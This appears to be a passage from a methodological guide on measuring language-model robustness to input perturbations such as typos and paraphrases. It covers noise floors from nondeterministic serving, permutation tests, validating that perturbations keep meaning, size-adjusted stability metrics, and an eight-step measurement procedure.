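Atil and colleagues suspect that outputs vary between identical runs because of the methods companies use to serve many users efficiently, such as processing several requests together. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without such methods, the outputs were identical. The likely mechanism is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Grouping requests differently can change the order, and if two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

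Some newer models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore repeated one GPT-5 experiment three times. The success rate was close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 tasks. A stable average can therefore hide random variation between runs that matters when comparing individual outputs.

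### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose a model's 1 − SB averages 0.12 between repeated clean runs and 0.15 between clean and perturbed runs. The perturbation added 0.03, and the other 0.12, four fifths of the measured difference, would have been there without it. The next table adds a second hypothetical model.

| | Clean vs clean | Clean vs perturbed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
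| Model 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The perturbation affects Model 2 more than twice as much as Model 1, even though Model 2's clean and perturbed outputs differ less. A hospital that wants the same summary every time should look at the total difference, whatever its cause. The excess is more useful for deciding whether to correct typos before running the model.

The excess can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model gives one of two completely different wordings for the clean input, each half the time, and always gives the first wording for the perturbed input. The edit rate averages 0.5 between two clean runs and also 0.5 between a clean and a perturbed run, so the excess is zero even though the perturbation changed the model's behaviour. Running the perturbed input twice as well solves this. The perturbed outputs are identical, so their floor is 0, the average of the two floors is 0.25,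 and the excess over that average is 0.25.

Each score needs its own floor. If two clean summaries of an article have ROUGE-L scores of 0.40 and 0.44, the absolute PDR between them is 0.10 even without any perturbation. The floor for the signed PDR is close to zero.

If greedy decoding is perfectly repeatable, all the floors are zero and the altered input must have caused any difference. But a trivial edit might have had a similar effect. If "cut" and "reduced" have nearly equal scores, almost any edit to the article could change which one the model picks, and the rest of the summary might then differ too. Comparing the effect of the typos with that of a very minor edit, such as an extra space at the end of the article, helps to show whether typos in particular are the problem.

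Some of the results in *Brittlebench* are hard to interpret because it has no noise floor. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on each benchmark, and a single type of perturbation changed the ranking in 63 percent of cases. However, they ran each question only once per perturbation, so they can't say how often the ranking would have changed between two runs on the unperturbed questions. One swap is enough to change the ranking, so if each of the five neighbouring pairs had an independent 15 percent chance of swapping by chance, the ranking would change 56 percent of the time.

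The size of the changes is more informative. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt produced rankings that correlated with the originals at only about 0.65, compared with about 0.9 for extra spaces around punctuation. Random variation alone wouldn't explain this gap.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were correct into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to perturbations. Perturbations accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models. Romanou and colleagues describe this estimate as an upper bound, acknowledging that it includes random variation in the models' answers. For example, if a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly regardless of wording, its answers would still vary across the perturbed versions, and all of that variation would be counted as an effect of the perturbations.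 Separating out the random part would require running each version repeatedly.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose distribution-based perturbation analysis, a formal test for a single input. The test first runs the model k times on the clean input and k times on the perturbed one.

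The next step is to calculate two sets of similarities. The first compares each clean output with every other clean output, which gives k(k − 1)/2 values and shows how much the outputs vary without the perturbation. The second compares each clean output with each perturbed output, which gives k² values. With 20 runs of each input, that is 190 and 400 similarities. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine between embeddings of whole outputs, but the test works with any similarity measure, including Self-BERTScore or one minus the edit rate.

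The test then measures how far apart the two sets are, and this distance is the effect size. Rauba and colleagues mainly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap.

To find out whether the effect could be due to chance, the software pools all 2k outputs, randomly relabels half of them as "clean" and the rest as "perturbed", and calculates the effect size again. If the perturbation did nothing, the real labels are no different from random ones. After B rounds of relabelling, the p-value is

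$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

where c is the number of rounds with an effect at least as large as the real one. If 12 of 999 rounds meet this condition, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

The software shuffles outputs because the similarities aren't independent. With 20 runs, one odd clean output lowers 19 of the similarities in the first set and 20 in the second, and shuffling the similarities separately would count that one output as 39 unusual events. The original version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled similarities, and the 2025 version switched to outputs.

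The test's main advantage over comparing a single pair is that it can detect a change in how often something happens. If a wrong figure appears in 2 percent of clean outputs and 20 percent of perturbed ones, a single perturbed output will probably have the right figure, so comparing one pair would usually miss the change. Among 20 perturbed outputs, about four would have the wrong figure. However, the test can detect these errors only if they affect the similarity measure, and a single wrong figure may barely affect it.

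In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the four others to change them. GPT-4 partly matched this expectation. None of the medical roles had a significant effect, but only two of the other four did. The effect size was 0.22 for the doctor and 0.32 for the comedian. An effect size calculated from a small sample is above zero even when nothing has changed, so the 0.22 doesn't indicate a moderate change.

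A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a model is stable. The outputs of SmolLM-135M, a very small model, didn't change significantly when it was told to act as a comedian, but they may vary so much that a real change is hard to detect.

The result also depends heavily on the embedding model. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embedding models, although the effect sizes were only 0.02 to 0.09. Energy distance, an alternative to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gave significant results for all eight roles, while the divergence did so for only two. Adding "Act as a doctor" probably changes the answers slightly, and a sensitive enough test will detect that. The effect size is therefore more useful than the p-value for deciding whether a change matters.

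Most of the cost comes from generating the outputs. Running a clean article and three perturbed versions 20 times each produces 80 outputs, compared with four if each is run once. Rauba and colleagues estimate that embedding the outputs for a study of 50,000 perturbations would cost $2 to $13 at January 2025 prices.

Testing many inputs also requires a stricter threshold. With 100 articles and the usual threshold of 0.05, about five would appear to change by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 1,999 rounds of relabelling.

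Two clean and two perturbed outputs per article are enough if a researcher only wants to estimate the average excess over a test set. Any remaining compute is usually better used on more articles than on more runs per article.

### Whether the perturbation kept the meaning

Even a difference well above the noise floor counts against a model only if the perturbation kept the input's meaning. If a typo changes "30 percent" to "80 percent" in the article, output B can differ from output A and still be a correct summary of the perturbed input. All three scores would still penalise it, and the PDR would do so because the reference still contains the original figure.

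To prevent this, Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations and had the judge model check 2,400 questions. Three experts also checked 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and high-risk edit. The experts rated paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. The set included some deliberately bad paraphrases to test whether the experts were using the whole scale.

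However, the results suggest that the judge may have flagged too few questions. It flagged five of the 2,400, or 0.2 percent, but its verdicts matched the experts' only 94 percent of the time. Because it flagged so few, nearly all the disagreements are probably questions that only the experts flagged. The true failure rate for these edits could therefore be closer to 6 percent.

A validation error rate of 6 percent would matter because the measured effects are often of a similar size. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 78.6 percent of the original questions correctly and 74.4 percent of those with typos, a drop of 4.2 points. If the typos had made 6 percent of the questions unanswerable and the model got all of those wrong, that alone would lower accuracy by up to 4.7 points. This is a worst case, since a model can sometimes guess the intended question.

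The larger drops are harder to explain this way. The 21 percent figure in *Brittlebench* seems to come from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5 to 21.9 percent when five quotation marks were added to each side of the prompt. This is a PDR of 0.50, even though quotation marks don't remove any information. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Another problem is that a model can copy a perturbation into its output. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, the models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run even though the intended logic was right. A summary that repeats a typo from the article will also have a higher edit rate, even if the model understood the article.

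Checking every perturbed input is safer than checking only a sample. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 5,673 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems and rejected about a fifth of those versions. The checks included confirming that the important numbers were still there and, for most types of perturbation, that the altered text still implied the original. Such checks also need testing. When Tran gave the judge model perturbations meant to change the content, it labelled 15 percent of them as having the same meaning.

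Differences between implementations also cause error. According to Tran, researchers usually write their own code for each perturbation, and small differences in that code make results hard to compare across studies. *Perturber* gives every perturbation a fixed name, parameters and random seed, so the same settings always produce the same text, except when the perturbation uses a language model, as paraphrasing does. The order in which perturbations are combined also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first gives "Helloworld".

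### How large the perturbation was

A model may seem more sensitive to one perturbation than to another only because the first changed more of the input. Paraphrasing an article usually alters far more words than adding typos does, so a higher 1 − SB for paraphrase doesn't show that a model handles paraphrases worse than typos.

One solution is to keep the size of the perturbation constant. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SALMAN* to test a method for predicting which inputs are fragile. The method takes an input and each of its neighbours (other inputs with similar embeddings) and divides the distance between them in the model's last layer by their distance in its first layer. The input's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours, where γ is this ratio. The score is lowest, at 2, when the model preserves distances exactly, and rises to about 8.1 if the model doubles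 or halves them.

Cheng and colleagues took the 1 percent of inputs with the lowest scores and the 1 percent with the highest, then deleted, inserted and swapped text in both groups, keeping the Levenshtein distance the same. For GPT-2 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the BERTScore F1 was 0.9992 for the robust group and 0.9965 for the fragile one. One minus F1 was more than four times as high for the fragile inputs (0.0035 against 0.0008), though both values are tiny. The cosine similarity between sentence embeddings before and after the edits differed much more between the groups, at 0.9990 for the robust inputs and 0.9153 for the fragile ones.

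The cosine result follows partly from the method itself, which selects inputs according to how the model's embeddings spread out. The BERTScores may also be of little use for measuring changes in outputs, since the SST-2 task is only to label a sentence as positive or negative. Still, the experiment shows that edits of equal size can have very different effects on different inputs. A comparison of two models should therefore use exactly the same perturbed inputs for both, not just perturbations of the same strength.

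Golsefid lets the size vary and adjusts for it afterwards. The magnitude of a perturbation is one minus the similarity between the original and altered text, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length. Changing "cut" to "cuts" gives a similarity of 6/7 and a magnitude of 0.14. The overall measure, called Stability, is the share of correct answers weighted by magnitude:

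$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here mᵢ is the magnitude of perturbation i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If a model answers correctly after two perturbations of magnitude 0.1 each but not after one of magnitude 0.6, its accuracy is 0.67 and its Stability is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

GPT-4o-mini answered 89 percent of the original problems correctly. Its Stability was 0.87 when the problems were paraphrased but 0.65 when relevant but unnecessary material was added. The stronger model o4-mini answered 98 percent of the original problems correctly, and its Stability was 0.97 for paraphrases and 0.99 with the added material.

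Despite its name, Stability measures correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. Magnitude is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because a long harmless paragraph has a larger magnitude than a single misleading word. Plotting output change against input change avoids the need to choose weights and can reveal patterns that an average hides. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of perturbations in each prompt, accuracy fell fairly steadily with typos but fluctuated with extra spaces and blank lines.

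Golsefid also records the size of the actual change rather than the requested one. If a language model is asked for a heavy paraphrase but produces a light one, the paraphrase counts as light.

### A measurement procedure

The following steps combine these precautions with the three scores.

1. **Validate the perturbations.** Check that each perturbed input should still produce the same output, and have people review a sample that includes some known failures. Report how many inputs were rejected, along with the code, settings and random seed, and measure how much of each input changed.
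2. **Fix the decoding settings.** Use the same model version, temperature and length limit for every run. Greedy decoding on one's own hardware gives the lowest noise floor, but if users will get sampled outputs, test those as well.
3. **Repeat the clean runs.** Produce at least two outputs for each clean input, and preferably two for each perturbed input. Alternate between clean and perturbed runs, so that changes at the company hosting the model affect both equally. Calculate a noise floor for each score.
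4. **Add a random-pair ceiling.** Compare each clean output with the perturbed output for a different input. If 1 − SB averages 0.60 for these pairs, the excess of 0.03 in the example above covers about 6 percent of the distance from the floor (0.12) to the ceiling.
5. **Compute the three scores for each type of perturbation.** Keep them separate instead of adding them up, and give both the signed and the absolute PDR.
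6. **Bootstrap over inputs.** Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original inputs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the averages. Do this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results. Keep all the outputs for an input together, because they aren't independent. If the excess varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.20, an average of 0.03 over 100 articles could easily be due to chance, but over 1,000 articles it probably isn't.
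7. **Read the worst cases.** Look at the outputs that changed most on each score, and also at a random sample of the others, since a wrong figure can leave all three scores almost unchanged.
8. **Report the settings.** For BERTScore, give the encoder, the layer and whether the scores are rescaled. For the edit rate, give the method of splitting text into words and the divisor. Without these, other people can't reproduce the numbers or compare them with their own.
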